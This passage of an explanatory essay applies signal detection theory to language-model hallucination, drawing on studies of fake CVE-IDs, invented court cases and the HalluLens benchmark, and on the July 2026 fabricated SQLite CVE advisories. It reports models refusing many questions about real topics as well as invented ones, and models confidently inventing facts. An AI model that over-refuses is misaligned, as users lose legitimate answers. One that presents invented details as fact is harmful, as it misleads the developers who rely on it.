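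The researchers then looked at the scores the model assigns to possible next words before it produces one. The score for YES was always higher than the score for NO, but the margin tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid. Ranking the problems by this margin gave an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.96 for a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Most of the information was therefore still present in the final scores, but the threshold for saying YES was far too low. Moving the threshold to a value chosen on other problems raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, mostly by shifting the margins so that about half fell below the threshold.

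They also gave the model a harder task, in which an ant makes several moves on a grid and the model must check a statement of where the ant ends up. With four to six moves, the model again answered YES every time, but the AUC was only 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe, so there was almost no information to recover. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate were 100% in both tasks, so those rates alone couldn't show that the model had most of the relevant information in one task and hardly any in the other. The inference from 96% and 97% is weaker still, because the rates in the CVE study don't record the model's own answers.

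The logic problems contained all the information needed to solve them, whereas judging a CVE-ID depends on memory. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined a case closer to that. In two of Google's Gemma 2 models, one internal feature was active for names the model knew, such as LeBron James, and another for names it didn't, such as an invented player called Wilson Brown. Asked about Wilson Brown, the chat version of the model declined to answer, but artificially strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about him. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller model decline nearly all questions about unfamiliar names, and even one about a famous basketball player. So a model can have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still, under outside pressure, invent details. ChatGPT could have been in that position with the fake CVE-IDs,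 although a string of digits is much harder to recognise than an athlete's name.

Other recent papers report similar gaps, some more convincingly than others. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model he tested, including negated statements, on which several models answered poorly. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) studies recall and reports weaker signals. Measures taken from the models distinguished failed from successful answers with scores between 0.52 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' own ratings of whether they would know the answer were not reliably better than chance. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a probe that separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUC of 98.2%, although the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards.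 The paper presents this as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does, but subtracting a hit rate from an AUC isn't meaningful, because the hit rate depends on a criterion and the AUC doesn't. A very cautious criterion could produce a hit rate of 45% even in a model whose answers made full use of the information.

None of this is evidence that ChatGPT could recognise real CVE-IDs in 2024. It may well have had almost no relevant information, especially if most of the sample was obscure. The 95 unrelated descriptions suggest this, since they show that it could rarely recall the records. The near-equal plausibility ratings are not further evidence for it.

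### Are equal rates proof enough of failure?

A reader who only wants to know whether to trust ChatGPT's advisories could reasonably find d′ unnecessary. If a developer receives a believable advisory for a vulnerability that doesn't exist, the harm is the same whether ChatGPT lacked the information or ignored it. The rater also accepted fake and real IDs alike, so its verdicts were useless for sorting them. Treating "Reliable" as "real" gives 99 correct answers out of 200, or 49.5%.

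The objection is wrong to treat the failure as one problem with one remedy. Becoming more sceptical would not help the developer reading the texts much. If d′ is zero, being stricter raises the rejection rate equally for advisories about fake and real IDs, and at a c of 0 the developer would reject half of each. The developer needs better evidence, such as the record in a public database.

With only the 96% and 97%, a developer has no basis for choosing between rewriting ChatGPT's prompt and connecting the model to a database, because the right remedy depends on whether the model had information that could separate real IDs from fake ones, and on whether that information affected its output scores. If the model had useful information that the prompt suppressed, then allowing it to answer "unknown", or asking for a confidence rating and choosing a sensible cut-off, might prevent many invented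 advisories with very little effort. If the information was there but didn't affect the output scores, a different cut-off would achieve nothing, and developers would need access to the model's internals or further training. If the model had no such information, a probe would find nothing, and a more cautious prompt would make ChatGPT decline real and fake IDs equally often. Only a database lookup or new training data could then help it tell them apart. Villuri and colleagues could distinguish these cases because they measured the output scores and internal activations as well as the answers.

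## Asking a model whether something exists

For their second question, Abdullah and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether each of the 100 fake CVE-IDs was real or fake, and it flagged none as fake. Unlike the plausibility ratings of 96% and 97%, this result concerns ChatGPT's own verdicts. But the paper reports no answers for the 100 real IDs, so the test has a false-alarm rate but no hit rate, and d′ cannot be calculated from it.

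### What the missing hit rate could have been

If ChatGPT called all 100 fakes real, its false-alarm rate was 100%, or 99.5% with the log-linear correction. The table gives d′ and c for several possible results on the real IDs, with the same correction.

| Real IDs that ChatGPT calls real | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 0 | −2.6 |
| 99 of 100 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| 90 of 100 | −1.3 | −1.9 |
| 50 of 100 | −2.6 | −1.3 |

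A positive d′ was impossible, because the false-alarm rate was 100% and no hit rate can exceed that. The top row describes a model that labels every ID real. The bottom row describes a model that accepts every fake and rejects half the real IDs. This would be much stranger, because the model would be separating the two groups in the wrong direction. Up to five rejections of real IDs could easily be due to chance, by Fisher's exact test.

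The missing hit rate hardly matters to a developer who wants to catch fakes, because a check that never flags a fake is useless. It matters more for judging what ChatGPT knew, but even accepting all 100 real IDs would not have settled that. A model that accepts 99.9% of real IDs and 98% of fakes in the long run has a d′ of about 1, which means it has some ability to tell them apart, yet it would accept all 100 real and all 100 fake IDs in about one test out of eight.

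It is also unclear what counted as a failure. The paper prints its prompts for the first and third questions but not for this one, and its results table has only two categories, "Detected" and "Not detected". The conclusion says that ChatGPT "consistently identifies them as real". But if some replies only advised the user to check a database, they would also have been counted as "Not detected", and ChatGPT's criterion would be less lenient than it looks.

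The missing hit rate would have mattered far more if ChatGPT had flagged, say, 60 of the fakes. d′ would then be about 1.9 if the hit rate were 95%, but 0 if it were 40%, because the model would be rejecting real and fake IDs equally often.

### Real and invented court cases

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 on American case law, using random samples of 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts. In the simplest task, the researchers gave each model the name, citation and year of a case and asked whether it was real, allowing only "yes" or "no". Every case in the main test was real, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got a perfect score. To check for this, the researchers repeated the question with invented cases such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong, 656 F.3d 262*,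 which combine plausible parties with the right series of law reports.

These results are for the appeals courts, with 5,000 real and 1,000 fake cases. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the published rates, with the log-linear correction applied to Llama 2's false-alarm rate of zero.

| Model | Yes to real cases | Yes to fake cases | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.7% | 79.9% | 1.9 | −1.8 |
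| PaLM 2 | 97.5% | 67.4% | 1.5 | −1.2 |
| Llama 2 | 84.3% | 0% | 4.3 | +1.1 |
| GPT-4 | 76.3% | 3.4% | 2.5 | +0.6 |

On real cases alone, GPT-3.5 scores highest of the four models and GPT-4 scores lowest. Including the fake cases reverses that order. GPT-3.5 has lower sensitivity than GPT-4, meaning it is worse at telling real cases from fake ones. Its near-perfect score on real cases came from a very lenient criterion, which is a strong tendency to answer that a case is real.

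Dahl and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 tend to affirm any case, while GPT-4 and Llama 2 "simply prefer to deny the existence of any case". The results support the first claim, but the second is too strong. GPT-4 answered yes to three quarters of the real appeals cases and to very few fakes, so it leaned only moderately towards no. Llama 2 did answer no to practically every real case in another version of the test, where the prompt began with three worked examples, the last of them a fake case with the answer "No". The change of prompt lowered its hit rate on appeals cases from 84% to zero, presumably by moving the criterion. The researchers didn't test fake cases with that prompt, so its effect on sensitivity is unknown.

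They also suggest that the models may have no knowledge of many of the cases. All four values of d′ are well above zero, so the models had some evidence to use, but it need not have been knowledge of case law. A model could reject a name like SolarFlare Technologies simply because it looks invented. Llama 2 has the highest d′ in the table, yet it was wrong 99.9% of the time when asked for the citation of an appeals case. All four models also said yes to real district court cases more often than to real Supreme Court cases, although they did far better on Supreme Court cases in the other tasks. However, three of the four were better at rejecting fake Supreme Court cases than fake district court cases, as one would expect if they had knowledge of most real Supreme Court cases. GPT-3.5, for example, accepted 66% of the fake Supreme Court cases and 97% of the fake district court ones.

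So d′ here measures how well a model could separate two particular lists by any means, including the style of the names. CVE-IDs make a cleaner test because a number reveals much less about whether it is real than a name does. The four models date from 2023, and their rates are now only of historical interest, but the reversal between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could happen in any test that uses only real items.

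### Tests with one kind of item

Benchmarks for invented facts often use only one kind of item. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models about things that don't exist. They made some of the names by mixing words from real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checked these names against databases. For the rest, they had language models invent businesses, events and products, and searched the web to make sure nobody used the names. A typical prompt was "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." Another language model judged whether each reply treated the thing as real, and agreed with human judges about 95% of the time.

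The resulting false acceptance rate is a false-alarm rate. Averaged over the two kinds of name, it ranged from 6.9% for Llama 3.1 405B to 86.4% for a small Mistral model. It depended heavily on how the researchers made the names. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the mixed names but only 19% of those that language models had invented. The rate is a fair measure of how often users who ask about something imaginary will get a made-up answer, but it does not show whether a model with a low rate recognises invented names or just declines a lot of questions. Google's Gemma models, for example, refused questions about both invented and real medicines.

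Another part of the same benchmark provides a partial control. There, Bang and colleagues asked short factual questions based on Wikipedia and counted refusals. If an attempted answer counts as a yes, the two tests together give a rough d′ and c.

| Model | Accepted invented names | Refused questions on real topics | Rough d′ | Rough c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9% | 56.8% | 1.3 | +0.8 |
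| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 83.1% | 0.2 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% | 1.9 | −0.8 |
| Mistral Nemo | 83.5% | 1.1% | 1.3 | −1.6 |

Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Nemo are at opposite ends of the first column but have the same rough sensitivity. Llama 3.1 8B has the second-lowest false acceptance rate of the 13 models but almost no sensitivity.

These figures are weak evidence, because the two tests require different things of the model. A model may decline to say who played flute on a song even if it would classify the song as real. On longer questions about better-known Wikipedia topics, Llama 3.1 405B refused only 8.9% of the time, and using that rate instead would raise its d′ to 2.8. A proper control would use the same open question with real animals and medicines, and the researchers already had databases full of both.

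All 13 models date from 2024, and there seem to be no comparable scores for the frontier models of late 2026. *HalluCVE* (2026) tested five models on 1,000 CVE entries from 2022 to 2026. Its "Hallucination Index" combines four signals, including whether the text agrees with the true record and whether different models contradict one another. The five models' average scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.82. For vulnerabilities made public after a model's training ended, up to 100% of answers were confabulated, often with high confidence.

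All of these entries are genuine, so *HalluCVE* can't measure how well a model tells real IDs from fake ones. Even for the late vulnerabilities, "yes" would be the right answer to whether they exist. The entries can instead be used to test how well a model distinguishes records it has seen from those it hasn't. In that test, the earlier vulnerabilities are the signal and the later ones are the noise, so inventing a description of a later one is a false alarm. The hit rate would be the share of earlier entries that the model attempts to describe. This differs from the index, which also depends on whether the description is right.

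The false alarms on late entries are still informative because the ID includes the year. If a model's training ended in 2025, the year in a CVE-2026 ID is a strong clue that the training data didn't cover that vulnerability. If the model describes the vulnerability anyway, it is probably failing to use the clue or applying a very lenient criterion. This is less certain for IDs from the year in which training ended, and models often give only a vague date for when that was.

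The same ambiguity affects a related failure in code review. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey, cites a 2024 finding by Ullah and colleagues that models report vulnerabilities even in harmless code. The survey offers two explanations. One is that a request to find flaws implies that there are some, which would shift the criterion. The other is that models react to words such as "memcpy", a function often involved in memory bugs, whether or not the code is safe, which would mean low sensitivity. A test would need to include flawed code as well to distinguish between these explanations.

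### Asking directly and asking in passing

A prompt can take for granted that something exists, as most of those in *HalluLens* did, or it can ask outright whether it exists. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. Thirteen models wrote multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 academic subjects. For half of the questions, the model first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about the concept. Other models then answered the questions without seeing the paragraph. They chose the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct 86% of the time when it had written a paragraph first, and 54% of the time when it hadn't. Guessing would give 25%. Models evidently invent things in similar ways, which may help explain why one model's inventions look familiar to another.

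To find out whether the models noticed that the concepts were fictional, the researchers added a fifth option saying the question had no answer because the concept didn't exist. Separately, they showed the models the paragraphs and asked whether each described a real concept. The models recognised the fiction much more often when asked directly than by choosing the fifth option. Zhou and colleagues infer that models can often identify fiction when asked but fail to use that knowledge in another task.

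This may well be right, but two other explanations are possible. The direct question came with a whole paragraph, which offers more evidence than a quiz question does. Asking whether a concept is real may also make a model more likely to answer "no". That was the correct answer for every paragraph, so a model that called everything fictional would have scored 100%. Including paragraphs about real concepts or reversing the wording of the question would have exposed such a bias.

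GPT-4 showed a similar contrast on court cases. When asked directly whether fake appeals cases existed, it accepted only 3.4% of them. But when Dahl and colleagues asked what a real judge had argued in an imaginary dissent from a real case, it supplied an argument for 84% of appeals cases. Llama 2 almost never accepted the imaginary dissents, but this was partly because it often denied that the real case or judge existed. In the CVE study, asking directly made no visible difference, since ChatGPT flagged none of the fakes. A bare number may not have contained enough detail for ChatGPT to identify it as fake.

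### Writing false statements and recognising them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a connection between generating text and judging it. They define a classification task, "Is-It-Valid", in which half of the items are true statements from the training data and half are drawn at random from the N plausible falsehoods. Any language model can do the task, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It classifies a statement as valid if that probability is above 1/N, so 1/N acts as the criterion.

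The hit rate H is then the share of true statements above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of false ones above it. The theorem sets a minimum for how often the model will generate falsehoods:

share of output that is false ≥ (1 − H) + FA − two small terms

The proof is short. There are FA × N falsehoods above the threshold, each with a probability of more than 1/N, so together they take up more than FA of the model's output. Below the threshold lies a share 1 − H of true text. A well-calibrated model puts the same share of its own output there, and hardly any of that can be true, because true statements are few compared with N and each gets at most 1/N. Adding the two parts gives the result. One small term is the ratio of true statements to false ones, and the other is the model's miscalibration at the threshold. (The paper writes (1 − H) + FA as twice the error rate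 on the mixed items, which is the same thing.)

A model with an H of 84% and an FA of 16% would therefore generate falsehoods at least about 32% of the time, and a model with no sensitivity would do so almost all the time. For CVEs, a true statement might pair an ID with the product it affects, and the falsehoods would pair the same ID with each of the other products.

The theorem applies to base models, which have learned to imitate text but haven't been trained further as assistants. Kalai and colleagues argue that such models can't judge facts that follow no pattern and rarely appear in the training data. In their birthday example, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% wrong, because the number of facts seen once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. CVE numbers are similarly arbitrary, but several databases copy the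 same records, which should help a model judge them.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by training very simple language models on facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. They also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples could reduce false statements by up to 40%, but made the models less well calibrated. The repeated examples contained no new facts, so the reduction in errors did not come from learning more facts.

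### Why grading favours an answer

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but it often doesn't, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to the way models are usually graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

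The formula for the best criterion leads to the same conclusion. Let the signal be the questions that the model would answer correctly and the noise be those that it would get wrong. Under this grading, the benefit of declining a question that the model would get wrong is zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the best criterion is infinitely lenient, whatever the model's sensitivity.

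In the *HalluLens* tests, for example, Llama 3.3 70B answered the short Wikipedia questions much more often than Llama 3.1 70B did.

| | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 40% |
| Wrong | 18% | 40% |
| Refused | 52% | 20% |

The newer version scores 40 points under ordinary grading, against the older version's 30. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, the newer version would score 0 and the older one 12. The newer version also accepted more invented names, 41% against 24%. This fits the argument but doesn't prove that benchmarks caused the change. Models of the same period refused from 1% to 83% of these questions, so developers evidently had some freedom to choose how often their models refused.

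The grading argument doesn't explain why ChatGPT called the fake CVE-IDs real, either. It explains why a model would avoid answering "I don't know", but "fake" would also have been a definite answer, and a correct one. A simpler explanation is that fake CVE-IDs are rare, so "real" is the safer guess.

### What a better criterion can't supply

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in each question. For example, the instructions might tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds 90%, because a wrong answer loses 9 points, a correct one scores 1, and "I don't know" scores 0. For a target of t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds t. Because the instructions state the penalty, a model can adjust its criterion for answering.

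Even a well-chosen criterion cannot give a model knowledge it lacks. The next table shows how much this matters. It assumes the 90% target, equal numbers of questions the model would get right and wrong, and the usual two bell curves.

| d′ | Best c | Answers, of those it would get right | Answers, of those it would get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 78% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.5% | 0.3% |
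| 0.5 | 4.4 | almost none | almost none |

The penalty removes nearly all the errors and keeps most of the correct answers if the model has good sensitivity, but if sensitivity is poor, it removes the errors by making the model stop answering, which loses the correct answers too.

Kalai and colleagues accept this. They point out that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates: it answers from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. Bang and colleagues similarly distinguish declining to answer, which prevents invented content, from looking up documents, which adds facts.

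## The fabricated SQLite advisories of July 2026

Looking up a CVE-ID can correct an invented answer only if the database is right. In late July 2026, the official catalogue contained records of flaws that did not exist. A new GitHub account had posted 55 advisories with CVE-IDs issued by MITRE, and researchers at JFrog, a software security company, judged 54 of them to be fabricated. Many of the 55 concerned SQLite, a database engine built into phones, browsers and many other products. The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* lists the other targets as an image library and an Arduino audio decoder.

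### From publication to rejection

MITRE had reserved the IDs in June and began publishing the SQLite records on 27 July. One of them, CVE-2026-51302, described a use-after-free in SQLite 3.41, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. A remote attacker could supposedly exploit this to run code. *CVE-2026-51302 sqlite* (2026), an entry in Red Hat's bug tracker, shows that an automatic import copied the description word for word the same day.

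The record soon had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. JFrog says that the NVD assigned the score and that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, agreed. But on 27 July, NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026) had no assessment by the NVD. The history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) shows that the 9.8 was added together with ratings in a format that CISA uses, so CISA was probably the source. Red Hat briefly scored the flaw 10.0, then lowered the score to 7.6. On 29 July, the Dutch national cybersecurity centre announced in NCSC-NL's *NCSC-2026-0268* (2026) that SQLite's developers had released updates to fix the flaw, which did not exist.

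By then, someone had already looked at the code. On 28 July, Nair (2026), in *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite*, asked the maintainers of the Linux distribution Fedora to deal with another of the reports. Petr Khartskhaev closed the request within five hours, calling that report and a related one "completely bogus". The next day, SQLite's creator warned in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026) that new CVEs against SQLite were probably fake. MITRE still published one more on 30 July (OpenCVE, *CVE-2026-51294*, 2026).

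MITRE withdrew the records on 31 July. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, wrote in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE seemed to have rejected the whole batch. According to the notice in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51297* (2026), that record was withdrawn because further investigation had found no security issue. Red Hat reported in *CVE-2026-51300* that its own analysis had found its products unaffected, and that SQLite's developers had confirmed the CVE was fictitious. The Dutch centre withdrew its warning on 3 August, explaining that a language model had very probably hallucinated the flaw. According to Hipp, MITRE never contacted SQLite's developers and withdrew the records because others had complained.

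### What the source code showed

*SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes how JFrog checked six of the advisories. The researchers read the source code of the SQLite versions concerned and built the official releases in isolated containers. They then ran each advisory's test payload, SQL meant to trigger the claimed flaw, and used AddressSanitizer to detect memory errors.

| CVE-ID | Score | What the source code showed | What the payload did |
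|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | SQLite gained the named function only in 2025, after version 3.41 | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | The release with the supposed fix left the file unchanged | Failed as invalid SQL |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | The cited lines contain a comment and a memory allocation | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | Version 3.41.0 lacks the named function | Failed as malformed JSON |
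| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | The cited lines are 3555 and 3575, but the file has 2,706 | Failed as malformed JSON |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | The named function takes different arguments, and the code clears the pointer at once | Ran normally |

Some of these findings are weaker than they look. A genuine report can give the wrong version number, and Khartskhaev found that lines 3555 to 3575 do exist in SQLite's newest branch. The advisory may therefore be based on recent code but give the wrong version. The three payloads that failed as invalid input never reached the code in question, so their failure doesn't show that the code is sound.

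The better evidence is that the described errors could not happen. In the newer JSON code, Khartskhaev saw that the function returns immediately each time it frees memory, so it can't use that memory again. For CVE-2026-51302, Berger points out that the supposedly faulty function doesn't free memory at all. It only puts the number of a temporary register back on a list for reuse.

Berger gives details for only these six, so the figure of 54 out of 55 rests on JFrog's judgement. Hipp's account supports the figure, since a random sample of the SQLite reports had turned up no valid ones by 29 July. JFrog also ran the advisories through GPTZero, which flagged them as AI-written. This is poor evidence that the flaws are fake, because AI also finds real ones. Voss writes in *Six Bugs That Never Existed* that SQLite's release 3.53.4 consisted mostly of fixes for bugs that AI had found.

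### A real ID for a flaw that doesn't exist

The fake IDs in the 2024 study had no records. In *Leave AI Slop out of CVE; Humans Make Mistakes Just Fine*, Jericho complains about the same kind of error in AI-written security news, where companies post CVE-IDs that are invented or belong to something else. Looking up the ID exposes such an error. But a developer who looked up CVE-2026-51302 on 28 July would have found an official record, which would have made the false claim more convincing.

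Asking whether a CVE is real therefore means asking both whether an authority issued the ID and whether the software has the flaw. The second question doesn't always have a clear answer. SQLite's own list of CVEs includes flaws in other programs, and a real memory error whose record wrongly describes it as allowing remote code execution. The developers write that CVEs mostly report actual bugs, but that few SQLite CVEs give an attacker any new capability.

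MITRE's rejection didn't reach every copy of the records at once. In OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) still had the original description and a score of 7.5 after an update on 1 August. OpenCVE showed the rejection notice next to a score of 10.0. CIRCL's copy of Red Hat's data for CVE-2026-51297 listed 107 products as unaffected but four as "fixed".

### Institutions that judged by plausibility

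In signal detection terms, advisories about genuine flaws are the signal here and fabricated ones are the noise. MITRE was an observer, and publishing a record was its "yes" response. Coopersmith explains that MITRE and most other authorities that assign IDs for other people's software work on an "honor system". They trust the requester because they often lack the money, software or information to verify a report themselves.

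The CVE Program's rules let a numbering authority of last resort, which handles requests that no other authority covers, skip notifying suppliers that aren't numbering authorities themselves, such as SQLite. A participant in Hipp's forum thread argued that MITRE had been acting as an ordinary authority, in which case it should have contacted SQLite.

Later stages could have caught the fakes, but Berger notes that none of them requires anyone to reproduce a bug. NIST's analysts used to examine incoming records by hand but cut back in February 2024 when submissions surged. The Next Web reports a backlog of more than 27,000 records by the end of 2025.

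Assigning a severity score is slightly different from saying that a vulnerability is real. The analyst works out how bad the flaw would be if the description were true, and need not check whether it is. The ratings that accompanied the 9.8 score included "poc", meaning that a proof of concept was available, which it was, but it didn't work. The scoring process resembles the prompt in the 2024 study, which presupposed that each vulnerability existed and asked for the details.

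The agreement of several institutions added little information about the flaw, because they were not independent. Red Hat had imported MITRE's text, and the Dutch centre cited Red Hat.

### Stricter reading and better evidence

If fabricated and genuine advisories are equally plausible as texts, reading submissions more sceptically would only move MITRE's criterion, and MITRE would reject the same share of each. Sensitivity improves when the observer uses evidence that differs between the two groups, such as whether an advisory matches the source code. A genuine advisory usually does, and its payload usually causes an error, while a fabricated advisory can match only by luck.

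Some of the warning signs Berger lists, such as references to missing functions or to lines past the end of a file, are strong, but a reader needs the source code to notice them. Others, such as an empty product field or the lack of any mention by the supplier, are visible in the record but weaker. Three of the six fabricated records had a specific SQLite version in the product field, while a participant in the forum thread notes that MITRE often leaves this information out of its records. SQLite's developers often hear of genuine CVEs only after fixing the bug, so a new one may be missing from their list. A strict reader who relied on these weaker signs would reject many genuine records too.

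Rejecting by source is also imperfect. If MITRE did reject the whole batch, it withdrew the ID for the one advisory that JFrog thought described a real bug.

An AI model could do some of the checking. Hipp reports that the Linux company SUSE ran many of the CVEs through Anthropic's Claude, which concluded that they were fabricated. Because nearly all of them were fabricated, this result shows a low false-alarm rate but doesn't measure the hit rate.

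### How much a yes should change the odds

Suppose an observer accepts an advisory. The odds that it describes a real flaw are then:

posterior odds = prior odds × H/FA

The prior odds are the number of real advisories per fake one before anyone judges them. The formula works because the observer accepts a share H of the real advisories and a share FA of the fake ones. SQLite's list has eight IDs from 2026, two for the same genuine bug and six for fabricated bugs, so prior odds of 1 to 3 are a reasonable illustration.

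Nobody has measured H and FA for MITRE or CISA. With the plausibility rates from the 2024 study, H/FA is 0.96/0.97, or 0.99. A yes would lower the odds that the flaw is real from 0.333 to 0.330, and the probability from 25% to 24.8%. If 95% of advisories were real, the probability would stay at 95%. In both cases the reader would learn almost nothing from the verdict. An institution that accepts everything has an FA of 100%, so its H/FA can't be above 1.

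A stricter criterion can make a yes more informative, but only if the observer has some sensitivity. With a d′ of 1 and a strict criterion of c = +1, H is 31% and FA is 6.7%, so H/FA is 4.6, but the observer rejects more than two thirds of the real advisories. With a d′ of 0, H equals FA at every criterion, so the ratio is always 1.

### The best criterion for given costs

Landy's formula for the best criterion follows from comparing expected payoffs. Let x be the strength of the evidence, measured from the midpoint between the two curves. The observer should say yes when the expected benefit of accepting a real advisory outweighs the expected cost of accepting a fake one:

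P(real) × V(real) × f(x given real) > P(fake) × V(fake) × f(x given fake)

P and V are the shares and stakes in Landy's formula, and f is the height of each kind's bell curve at x. The best criterion lies where the two sides are equal. In the words of *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, a study of animals' choices, it is at the intersection of the two scaled distributions. Moving everything except the curves to the right gives a threshold called β:

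f(x given real)/f(x given fake) > β, where β = [P(fake) × V(fake)]/[P(real) × V(real)]

For two normal curves of equal width, the ratio on the left is e to the power d′x. Taking logarithms gives d′x > ln β, so the formula shortens to:

best c = ln β/d′

A hypothetical security team with a d′ of 1 loses one day when it acts on a fake advisory and five days when it ignores a real one. When a quarter of the advisories are real, β is 3 × 1/5, or 0.6, and ln β is −0.51. Because d′ is 1, the best c is also −0.51, which is somewhat lenient because misses lose more time than false alarms. The next table compares this team with two others that lose the same number of days to each kind of error.

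| d′ | Best c | H | FA | Days lost per 100 advisories | Accepted advisories that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 75 | 25% |
| 1 | −0.51 | 84% | 50% | 57 | 36% |
| 3 | −0.17 | 95% | 9% | 13 | 78% |

When d′ is 0, the two curves have the same height everywhere, so the ratio on the left is 1 for every advisory. The observer therefore does best by accepting every advisory if β is below 1 and rejecting every advisory if β is above 1. In this example, accepting everything loses 75 days, rejecting everything loses 125, and accepting a random half loses 100.

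The formula also helps explain MITRE's leniency. If 95% of submissions were real and both kinds of error were equally bad, the best c for a d′ of 1 would be about −2.9, which means accepting practically everything. An honor system is therefore sensible while nearly everyone is honest, but not when fabricated advisories are common, and they now take very little effort to produce. Hipp's advice to assume that new SQLite CVEs are fake puts the criterion at the other extreme. It suits a β above 1, for example when most advisories are fake and both errors are equally bad, but following it would also mean dismissing the next genuine flaw.

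Checking the code also takes time. In the example, raising d′ from 1 to 3 saves 44 days per 100 advisories, so checking an advisory is worthwhile if it takes less than about 0.44 of a day. Voss estimates that examining one report takes an afternoon, so a single team would spend about as much time as it saved. A check is much easier to justify at an institution whose records thousands of teams use, because it could save all of them from doing their own. But such institutions have little time to spare. In the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), participants reported sharply higher workloads, more effort to separate useful findings from noise, and only limited relief from automation.

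## Factual questions at different temperatures

A language model's temperature setting governs how often the model departs from its most probable next word. Cacioli's *LLMs as Signal Detectors* tested whether raising the temperature would move the criterion and leave sensitivity alone. The prediction failed because changing the temperature also produces new answers, whereas MITRE could apply a stricter standard to the same submissions. The study also compared correct answers with the models' own errors, and that result bears directly on whether plausibility is a sign of truth.

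### Temperature and the evidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score s for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them. At temperature T, a token's probability is proportional to e^(s/T). If there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one has an 88% chance of being drawn at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2.

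Cacioli used three small open-weight models: Llama-3-8B-Base, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2, which makes 168,000 answers. Correct answers were the signal and wrong answers the noise. The evidence for an answer of L tokens was its average log-probability:

evidence = (1/L) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ is the probability of the second given the first, and so on. An answer whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores −0.51, the same as if both probabilities were 0.6. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long.

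The analysis counts an answer as a "yes" if its evidence is above a cut-off. The models answered every question, so they never accepted or rejected anything. The criterion c therefore describes how high the log-probabilities are relative to the cut-offs.

### Why a new temperature is not just a new criterion

In a hearing test, paying listeners more for hits makes them say yes more often but doesn't change the tones. Cacioli predicted that temperature would work like those payments, changing c but not AUC. But when Llama-3-8B-Base was tested on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.15, and c changed too.

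| Temperature | AUC | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | −2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | −2.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.84 | −1.9 |
| 2.0 | 0.86 | −1.4 |

The models had not become more knowledgeable. Accuracy fell as the temperature rose, in one model from 59.2% to 33.6%.

A made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right at a low temperature, and its log-probabilities separate these from the 40 errors with an AUC of 0.75. A higher temperature turns 20 of the correct answers into slips, where the model happened to draw an unlikely token. Slips are easy to detect because their log-probabilities are low, so assume an AUC of 0.95 for them alone. The AUC for all 60 errors is the weighted average, (40 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.95)/60, or 0.82. Sensitivity has risen only because the model now makes more errors that are easy to detect.

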